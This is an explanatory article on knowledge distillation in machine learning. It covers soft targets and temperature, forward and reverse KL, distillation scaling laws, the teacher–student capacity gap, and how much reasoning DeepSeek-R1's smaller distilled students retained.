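# Knowledge distillation: how much of a teacher model's ability and character passes to its students

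## What passes from a teacher model to a student, and by what means?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs may be probabilities or generated text. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers use distillation to fit a large model's abilities onto modest hardware, to merge several specialist models into one, and sometimes to learn from a competitor's model whose internals they cannot see. The teacher's weights are not copied into the student. The student learns only from the teacher's behaviour on some set of inputs, so anything else it picks up from the teacher must have been conveyed through that behaviour.

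Distillation is older than today's large language models. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil wanted the accuracy of an ensemble (many models with their predictions pooled) without the computation needed to run one. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, describe their method, which was to pass unlabelled data through the ensemble, record its scores, and train one small network on those scores. The small networks had about a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and often did just as well. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its present name and a more general form. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) extended it to models that write text, in this case translations.

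Hinton and colleagues thought people had been slow to explore distillation because they tend to equate a network's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how a network of another shape could have the same knowledge. They proposed thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Ba and Caruana's speech recognition results illustrate this. A network with a single hidden layer, trained on the correct labels, got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong. A network of about the same size, also with one non-linear hidden layer but trained on the scores of an ensemble, got 21.6% wrong, slightly better than a three-layer network of similar size (21.9%). The shallow network could therefore represent the better function, even though ordinary training on labels had not produced it.

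### Why the wrong answers matter

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a raw score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. An image classifier uses the same formula, with categories in place of tokens.

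An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, while the teacher's probabilities also rank the wrong ones. Hinton and colleagues point out that a good classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that this mistake is still many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat" for which the teacher's probabilities are 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The student learns from these probabilities that the cat in this picture looks rather like a fox. In text, a training document shows only the word its author chose after "she poured the tea into the", while a teacher's distribution also gives "mug" a probability close to that of "cup" and gives "carburettor" almost none.

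When a teacher is confident, its probabilities for wrong answers are so small that they hardly affect the training loss. In one of Hinton and colleagues' examples, a handwritten 2 has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. That thousandfold difference carries information about the shape of this particular 2, but a student trained on the raw probabilities would learn almost nothing from it. Raising the temperature, T, increases the small probabilities. At T = 20, counting only these three digits, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 7 become about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19. The student is trained at the same high temperature and then used at T = 1.

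Ba and Caruana skipped the probabilities and trained the student to match the teacher's logits directly, by squared error. Hinton and colleagues showed that this is a limiting case of their own method. At a high temperature T, and with each model's logits shifted to average zero, the gradient on the student's logit zᵢ is roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes, so training pulls the student's logits towards the teacher's. Because of the T² in the denominator, people who combine this loss with an ordinary label loss multiply it by T² first. But when Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones. They suggest that very negative logits are partly noise, and that a student far too small to match everything does better to ignore them.

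On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities.

Part of that gain may not come from what soft targets show about similarities between classes, such as foxes and cats. Fang and colleagues review work suggesting that soft targets also act as a regulariser, discouraging overconfidence much as mixing a little uniform probability into every label does. But another of the MNIST experiments is hard to explain that way. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still got 98.6% of the test 3s right once they had corrected a single number, its built-in bias against answering "3". Its only information about 3s came from the probability the teacher assigned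 to "3" for images of other digits, such as 2s, 5s and 8s, and uniform smoothing doesn't provide that information. This is also the earliest clear sign in the literature that a student can learn things that aren't apparent in its training examples.

### The channels and what each one requires

The richest channel gives the student the teacher's whole distribution at every position. Write c for the text so far, q(a | c) for the teacher's probability of token a, and p(a | c) for the student's. The loss at one position, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set it out, is

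L = −Σₐ q(a | c) log p(a | c) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot affect. Lowering the loss therefore means lowering the second term, the KL divergence from teacher to student, Σₐ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)], which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Many trainers add an ordinary loss on the correct text. Kim and Rush got better results by weighting the teacher loss and the ordinary loss equally than by giving the teacher loss a weight of 0.9.

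This channel requires the teacher's logits, or at least its probabilities, which in practice means having the weights or using a provider that shares these values. In its standard form it also requires a shared vocabulary, because the loss compares the two models' outputs token by token. If one model splits a word into two tokens and the other splits it into three, there are no matching entries to compare.

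Generated text demands much less. Anyone who can send prompts to the teacher and read the replies can collect it, and the vocabularies need not match, since the student splits the text into its own tokens. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply y, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the same loss used in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to reproduce given example answers. The only difference is that a model wrote the answers, which makes them synthetic data.

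Kim and Rush reached this loss by approximation. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible translations of a sentence, but there are exponentially many. So they kept only one, the best found by a search through the teacher's likeliest continuations, and trained the student on it as if it were the right answer. This worked better than matching the distributions word by word, even though that one translation held only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability for their English–German pair. On BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations, a student that picked its likeliest word at each step scored 14.7 without distillation, 15.4 with word-level distillation and 18.9 with teacher-written text. The teacher scored 17.7 when it also picked its likeliest word at each step, and 19.5 with the slower search.

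Distillation made the student's perplexity much worse, raising it from 8.2 to 22.7. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. But the share of probability the student gave its own top translation rose from 0.9% to 16.9%. Kim and Rush's explanation is that the student used its parameters to model only the translations close to the teacher's top choice, rather than the whole space of possible translations. The student therefore learned the teacher's best answer but little about the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives.

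Many distillers now sample replies from the teacher instead of searching for the best one. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by an AI company, notes that sampling leads on average to the same objective as using the teacher's full probability distributions. But a long stretch of text almost never recurs word for word, so at most positions the student gets only one sampled token instead of the teacher's probability for every possible token.

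In the remaining channel, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. This has the advantage of correcting mistakes the student actually makes. The trainer runs the student's text through the teacher to get the probability of each token, so the teacher can't be a closed model that returns only text, and in the standard form the vocabularies must again match. The simplest score is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*). Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

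The method for training a student on teacher scores comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs instead of showing it examples to copy. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for mathematics that has no teacher. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. The same mark applies to every token of an attempt, including the good steps in a failed one. With teacher scores, each token gets its own score instead.

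### Which way round the divergence runs

KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose that for three possible next tokens the teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). From teacher to student, with natural logarithms, the sum is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085 nats

A nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm. From student to teacher it is

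0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ −0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 ≈ 0.092 nats

The KL divergence from teacher to student is usually called forward KL, and the divergence from student to teacher is called reverse KL. The choice between them matters when the student cannot match the teacher's distribution, but makes little difference when the two distributions are close.

For example, a teacher might assign probabilities of 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one. One student concentrates on a single good continuation (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). Another spreads its probability almost evenly (0.34, 0.34, 0.32), and so writes the bad continuation about a third of the time. Forward KL is much lower for the second student (0.30) than for the first (1.24), while reverse KL is slightly lower for the first (0.58) than for the second (0.64). Forward KL averages over what the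 teacher would write, so it heavily penalizes a student that almost rules out a continuation the teacher is likely to write. Reverse KL averages over what the student would write, so it heavily penalizes a student that produces continuations the teacher is unlikely to write. Its penalty for dropping half of the teacher's good answers is relatively small.

The same weights explain which loss goes with which channel. Forward KL is an average over the teacher's writing, which is easy to estimate from teacher-written text, so fine-tuning on that text amounts to using forward KL. Reverse KL is an average over the student's writing, so estimating it requires text from the student. On-policy methods therefore tend to use reverse KL, but they don't have to. Song and Zheng treat the source of the text and the choice of divergence as separate decisions.

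### How much of the student can change

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the student. Many experiments instead use LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which takes less computing power. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small addition, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, and the rank r sets the maximum number of independent directions in the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 addition trains only 65,536 values, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 on two kinds of matrix.

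A LoRA's rank can be thought of as its storage space. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning on example answers until the data exceeded the LoRA's capacity, after which it learned more slowly. For reinforcement learning, rank 1 was enough. The company explains this by counting bits. A right-or-wrong mark gives at most one bit per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for a Llama model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million trainable numbers. Example answers supply information roughly in proportion to their length in tokens. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that a student takes in far more from a page of a teacher's writing than from a right-or-wrong mark, whether or not the trainer wanted all of it.

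### Measuring the result

Claims about how much "survives" distillation rest on different arithmetic, and the differences are large. The simplest figure is the share of the teacher's score retained: the student's score after distillation divided by the teacher's. Its weakness is that it credits distillation with whatever the student could do beforehand. The gap recovery rate takes that out:

(student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

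One measure of distillation is the share of the initial performance gap between student and teacher that it closes. Fu and colleagues call this the gap recovery ratio, and Acikgoz and colleagues call it distillation effectiveness. It is 0% if the student did not improve, 100% if the student caught up with its teacher, and above 100% if the student overtook its teacher.

Neither figure measures agreement, or fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, right or wrong. Researchers can measure it by counting the questions on which both models give the same answer, by computing a KL divergence, or, as Fu and colleagues do, by checking how far the two models' 16 most likely next tokens overlap.

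Here are three invented students of a teacher that gets 80 questions right out of 100.

| Student | Score before | Score after | Share retained | Gap recovered | Same answer as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 76 | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 20 | 68 | 85% | 80% | 65% |
| C | 60 | 66 | 82.5% | 30% | 84% |

Each student does best on a different measure. A has the highest score, but it started close to the teacher and gets different questions right. B learned the most. C gained little but is by far the most faithful copy, because it repeats nearly all of the teacher's mistakes. In general, a student's score is a poor guide to how often it agrees with the teacher. A student with 76 right could give the teacher's answer on as few as 56 of the questions or as many as 96.

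In a speech-recognition test by Hinton and colleagues, an ordinary model classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, an ensemble of ten models 61.1%, and a single model distilled from the ensemble 60.8%. The distilled model retained 99.5% of its teacher's score, but the ordinary model reached 96.4% of that score without distillation. A better measure is the share of the gap between the ordinary model and the ensemble that distillation closed, which was 86%.

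The share of the gap between teacher and untrained student that training closes is an unstable measure when the two score nearly the same, because the gap is the denominator. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), an experiment with students of under a billion parameters, warns of this problem and therefore also reports absolute changes. A single average can also hide large differences between measures. On summaries, the paper's student recovered 92% of the gap in length but 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source text.

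A student that agrees with its teacher also shares the teacher's errors. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) separates a student's error in copying its teacher from its error on the true task, and proves that a perfect copy has exactly the teacher's error on the task. When the copying is imperfect, a student can grow closer to its teacher while getting worse at the task. Acikgoz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring a student to 38.5% on a set of mostly mathematical tests, 3.6 points below its teacher, and then distilled that teacher into it on-policy. The student's reverse KL fell throughout, so by that measure it was becoming more like the teacher, but its score dropped to 28.4%. Its gap recovery rate was about −280%, which reflects the small original gap as much as the ten points lost.

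## How does a student's performance depend on its size, its teacher and the amount of data?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on. It usually predicts loss, which is the average of −log p over held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted such a law for distillation in *Distillation Scaling Laws*.

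"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports experiments with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some students were larger than their teachers. Each student learned from real text to match the teacher's whole distribution at every position (forward KL), with no extra loss on the actual next word. A temperature of 1 worked best at every size tested, unlike in Hinton and colleagues' work on digits. A sentence usually has many reasonable continuations, and the teacher's probabilities already show them at that temperature.

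### The formula

The starting point is a law for ordinary pretraining, which Busbridge and colleagues fitted to 73 runs:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted values are E = 1.220, A = 3355, B = 18186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452.

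For distillation, fitted to 697 runs, the law is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens it is distilled on. L̃_S, given by the first formula, is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants: c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, f₁ = 0.090, d₁ = 1.315, A′ = 2243, B′ = 24181, α′ = 0.321, β′ = 0.637 and γ′ = 0.764.

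Everything after the first L_T is the student's shortfall from its teacher, a product of three factors. The first, L_T^(−c₀), grows as the teacher improves, since a better teacher is harder to imitate. The second, in square brackets, depends on how the teacher's performance compares with what the student could achieve alone. It is close to 1 when the teacher is far ahead and drops to about 0.1 when the two are level. The third shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more text. The teacher's size and training data are not in the formula because Busbridge and colleagues found that they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

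Take a teacher of 1.82 billion parameters and a student of 546 million, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The first formula gives the teacher a loss of 2.25, and gives the student 2.51 if it trains without a teacher. The three factors of the shortfall are then

2.25^(−2.549) ≈ 0.126

[1 + (2.25 / (1.315 × 2.51))^11.1]^(−47.0) ≈ 0.52

(3.517 + 0.010)^0.764 ≈ 2.62

Their product is about 0.17, so the distilled student's predicted loss is 2.25 + 0.17 = 2.42. In a separate comparison of loss functions, Busbridge and colleagues report a measured loss of 2.42 for a pair of these sizes. (Reverse KL gave 2.70.)

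The formula's errors are about 1% at most, even when it extrapolates from weaker models to stronger ones. That is very good for a scaling law, but 1% of 2.42 is 0.024, about a quarter of what distillation gained in this example. The law is therefore more reliable for predicting large differences than for choosing between two similar teachers.

A bigger student does better: doubling the 546-million-parameter student to 1.09 billion parameters, on the same tokens, lowers the predicted loss to 2.36. More data also helps, but it helps ordinary training more. With ten times the tokens (109 billion), the 546-million-parameter student's predicted loss is 2.32 with or without the teacher. At 512 billion tokens, it is 2.29 with the teacher and 2.25 without. In the formula, a student with unlimited size and data matches its teacher's loss, so a mediocre teacher eventually limits the student.

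### Why a better teacher helps only up to a point

The predictions below are for a smaller student, with 198 million parameters, distilled on 128 billion tokens. Without a teacher it would reach 2.48.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 546 million parameters | 2.51 | 0.03 | 2.54 |
| 1.82 billion parameters | 2.25 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| 7.75 billion parameters | 2.00 | 0.46 | 2.47 |
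| A stronger teacher still | 1.89 | 0.59 | 2.48 |

Between the second and third rows, the teacher improves by 0.25 but the shortfall grows by slightly more, so the student gets worse. With the strongest teacher, the student does no better than it would without one. This is the capacity gap, a difference in strength large enough to make distillation less effective. The reversal in the table is small, close to the formula's error, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw it directly in their runs. As the teacher got stronger, the KL divergence between teacher and student rose in every case.

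They prove that the same thing happens in a simple mathematical model. Suppose the true function is a sum of many components, the teacher can represent the first m of them, and the student only the first n. Both also have a limit on the total size of their coefficients. While m is smaller than n, adding components to the teacher helps the student or at least does no harm. Once m passes n, a teacher at its limit can add components only by shrinking the coefficients of those the student can represent. The student then does worse, because it copies the shrunken coefficients and can't represent the added components.

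The best teacher therefore depends on the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for a given amount of data, the best teacher's loss falls steadily as the student grows. A stronger teacher can still help despite a capacity gap. In *Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of recommendation models, a smaller share of the teacher's advantage passed to the student when the teacher grew from 7 to 24 billion parameters, but the teacher had improved enough that the student still gained.

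### Students that end with a lower loss than their teacher

Some students outperformed their teachers when they were larger than the teacher and had enough compute, with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters. The formula can't predict this because its shortfall is always positive. These students had trained only on the teacher's probabilities, so they couldn't have got ahead by learning from the correct next words.

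The larger student's lead over its teacher was temporary. As the student trained on more teacher-labelled text, its loss stopped falling and rose towards the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues point out that a larger student can represent the teacher's function exactly, so enough examples will eventually make it match that function, including the mistakes. They don't claim to explain how the student first outperforms the teacher.

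*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers an explanation for linear models. In these models, a limit on resources acts as a regulariser that keeps the student from fitting its teacher too closely. The student improves only when the limit is neither too loose nor too tight, and the improvement disappears when there are too many teacher-labelled examples. This pattern matches the language-model results, but it is still a guess that the same mechanism operates in large networks.

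Students can surpass their teachers more easily when the loss also includes the real next word, and a teacher can evidently help even if it is no stronger than its student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student this way, using a teacher with the same size and amount of training that differed only in its random seed. The student's perplexity was 1.0% better than without the teacher on held-out text from the training source, and 3.5% better on text from other sources.

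### When distillation saves compute

Whether distillation is worthwhile depends largely on whether the teacher's compute is counted. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, and training it takes about three times as many. The comparison below applies these estimates to the 546-million-parameter student above and its 1.82-billion-parameter teacher. The last two columns are predictions from the two formulas.

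| Costs counted | Compute, relative to training the student | Loss from ordinary training with that compute | Loss from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1 | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| Also running the teacher on the student's text | 2.1 | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| Also training the teacher | 13 | 2.30 | 2.42 |

Distillation works much better than training the student without a teacher when the teacher's outputs are already available. When producing those outputs requires running the teacher, the two methods work about equally well for the same total compute. If the teacher also has to be trained, and only for this one student, using that compute to train the student for longer works far better.

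This example uses a fixed teacher and a fixed amount of student data. Busbridge and colleagues instead searched numerically for the best combination at each compute budget, and got the same general result. When a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary pretraining catches up. That amount grows with the student's size. When the compute budget includes training a teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining is better, except at very large budgets, where the two perform about equally. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students.

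The same search shows which kind of teacher to build. If running the teacher takes most of the compute, it should be fairly small and trained for much longer than usual, because it has to process every token the student trains on. If the developer can store the teacher's outputs and reuse them for many students, the teacher should have the usual balance of size and data, about 20 tokens per parameter.

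Saving the teacher's full distributions for about 2 trillion tokens would also require some 260 petabytes of storage. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, more than the gain from distillation in the example above. Giving the real next token 30% of the weight in the training loss brought the student's loss back to within 0.01 of the result with full distributions.

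### Is the gap one of size or of loss?

An older rule describes the capacity gap purely in terms of size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, worked with two families of small models, GPT-2 (140 million to 1.6 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion). They made each student by pruning its teacher, which means deleting the least important parts, and then distilled the teacher into what was left. The best teacher's size T and the student's size S fell almost exactly on a line:

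T ≈ 2.498 S − 11.498 ≈ 2.5 S

This relationship is called the law of capacity gap. The fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.996), but the best teacher size for each student is only approximate, because GPT-2 comes in only four sizes and the Pythia set had six.

They then tested the rule on students of 3 billion parameters, for which the best teacher should have about 7 billion. Llama 2 teachers of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 14%, 24% and 53% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Their students solved 8.1%, 5.3% and 3.6%. This order matches the prediction, but the students of the larger teachers may have done worse because pruning had damaged them more. Pruning down to 3 billion parameters removes a bit more than half of a 7-billion-parameter model, but about 96% of a 70-billion-parameter one.

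Busbridge and colleagues treat the linear rule as a special case of their own rule. When every teacher has the usual balance of size and data, larger teachers always have lower loss, so size and loss can stand in for each other. To separate their effects, Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers with the same compute but different splits between size and data. The students' losses fell on one smooth curve when plotted against teacher loss. In a toy problem with small networks, they also gave a teacher of fixed size more training data, and its student first improved and then got worse, which a rule based on size alone can't explain.

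One of Zhang and colleagues' results also counts against explaining student performance by teacher size alone. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the smallest Llama 2 teacher but had far more training, solved 49% of the GSM8K problems. Its 3-billion-parameter student solved 10.4%, more than any of the Llama 2 students. The teacher's strength alone also has trouble explaining this result, because the 70-billion-parameter teacher was about as good at maths but produced a much worse student. Pruning again complicates the comparison, since the Llama 3.1 student also inherited better weights.

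Lu and Liu's is the cleanest test so far. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and with six amounts of data, and distilled each into a student of 1.7 billion parameters without any pruning. Three of the teachers had almost the same perplexity on text from the training source, despite very different sizes. Their students improved on ordinary pretraining by these percentages:

| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Gain on the training source | Gain on other text | Gain on benchmarks |
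|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 8.0 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

On text from the training source, where Busbridge and colleagues also measured their losses, the teacher's loss is nearly all that matters about the teacher. On other text, the smallest teacher, which was trained on the most text, was clearly the best of the three. The benchmark scores are noisier, and the 4.3% gain is relative, amounting to less than two percentage points. The teacher's loss is therefore a good guide to the student's loss on the training source, but not to everything else a student might be wanted for.

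### From loss to skills

The fitted law provides little information about reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues found that scores on several standard English tests followed loss closely, but most of their models scored near chance on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They attribute this to their web training text. They also did not test training on teacher-written text, and *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) warns that findings about matching a teacher's probabilities don't automatically apply to training on reasoning traces.

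More data can also improve one skill at the expense of another. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) distilled a teacher into a model pruned to half the teacher's size, training it for a single task. Before distillation, the pruned model scored 40.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It recovered some general knowledge when the training data included the teacher's reasoning, but when it learned only from the teacher's direct answers, it lost more general knowledge as the amount of task data grew.

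A lower loss does not show which parts of the teacher have passed to the student. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), increasing the student's width from 10% to 100% of full size multiplied its agreement with the teacher's correct answers by about 2.4, but its agreement with the teacher's mistakes grew much faster.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, fitted a law to a skill directly. They used reinforcement learning to train teachers of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, then distilled them on-policy into students of the same five sizes. In their main fit, the student's best accuracy G follows

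1 − G = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^0.27 × (1 − G_T)^0.95

where G_T is the teacher's accuracy and sizes are in billions of parameters. Any teacher larger than the student counts as one of the student's size, because bigger teachers brought little or no further benefit. The smallest student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

In this law the student's error rate is almost proportional to the teacher's, but the teacher's size also matters. A teacher half the size of another with the same score leaves the student with about 17% fewer errors, provided neither teacher is larger than the student. This agrees with Lu and Liu's results on unfamiliar text, and it means a teacher's score, like its loss, doesn't fully determine how well it teaches. But the evidence for a separate effect of size is weak. In the 25 main pairings larger teachers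 were always better at maths, so those runs can't separate the effect of size from that of score. The estimate depends on five extra runs, whose teachers had themselves been distilled and scored lower than expected for their size.

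## How much reasoning ability did the students of DeepSeek-R1 keep?

The scaling laws for pretraining provide little evidence about reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from particular models. The best known are the six students of R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace, its step-by-step working, before each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and its students in January 2025 for anyone to download, and other researchers have since re-tested and imitated them many times.

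### The recipe

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek-AI first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of how to reason (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking.

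R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek started over from the same base model. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, collected a large set of answers, fine-tuned on those, and ran reinforcement learning again.

That set of answers was also the students' training data. The supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists 804,745 samples. About 395,000 are mathematics, 211,000 code, 178,000 general tasks such as writing and translation, and only about 10,000 science. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek sampled several answers each, kept the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The samples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total. DeepSeek trained each student on the set for two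 or three passes of supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

The reasoning traces in this data came from an intermediate version of R1, and much of the general data came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without R1's reasoning training. The finished R1 produced none of the data. The difference in reasoning ability between the intermediate and finished versions is probably small. The last two intermediate versions solved 30% and 33% of the hard problems on a coding test, and the finished R1 solved 34%.

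### What the students kept

The table gives each model's accuracy in a single attempt, with its score as a share of R1's in brackets. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench has problems from programming contests.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
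|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70.0 (88%) | 94.5 (97%) | 65.2 (91%) | 57.5 (87%) |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6 (91%) | 94.3 (97%) | 62.1 (87%) | 57.2 (87%) |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7 (87%) | 93.9 (97%) | 59.1 (83%) | 53.1 (81%) |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4 (63%) | 89.1 (92%) | 49.0 (69%) | 39.6 (60%) |
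| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5 (70%) | 92.8 (95%) | 49.1 (69%) | 37.6 (57%) |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9 (36%) | 83.9 (86%) | 33.8 (47%) | 16.9 (26%) |

Students with 14 billion or more parameters kept over 80% of R1's score on every test. For smaller students, the share depended heavily on the test. The smallest kept 86% on MATH-500 but only 26% on LiveCodeBench, and its GPQA score of 33.8% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 7-billion-parameter student beat the 8-billion one at mathematics, probably because its starting model already specialised in the subject. All six students learned from the same traces, so the table can't show whether a different teacher would have suited the small ones better. It also covers only reasoning, not other traits such as safety behaviour.

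Small students may keep less partly because they can't follow the teacher's reasoning. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, gave Qwen3 students the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution and let them finish it. On average, a student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion reached it 91.9% of the time.

The students do much better when each model makes 64 attempts at a problem and submits its most common answer. R1 and the 70-billion-parameter student then both score 86.7% on AIME 2024. The 32- and 7-billion-parameter students score 83.3%, the 14- and 8-billion ones 80.0%, and the smallest 52.7%. The 7-billion-parameter student is thus only one problem behind R1, although it trails by 24 points in single attempts. Most of R1's lead over it on this exam therefore comes from finding the right answer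 more consistently.

### What the students could do beforehand

DeepSeek's results table compares the students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but omits the scores of the models the students started from, which are needed to calculate the gap recovery rate. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) supplied some of these scores in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by testing the two smallest students and their starting models under the same conditions.

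For two larger students, the closest substitutes for the starting models are their chat-tuned versions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, and Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. The table combines scores from these papers with DeepSeek's, so its last three rows are rough comparisons.

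| Undistilled model | Test | Before | Student | R1 | Share retained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 79.8 | 36% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 51.7 | 84.9 | 97.3 | 87% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 52.3 | 79.8 | 66% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 97% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond | 24.5 | 49.0 | 71.5 | 69% | 52% |
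| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 91% | 89% |
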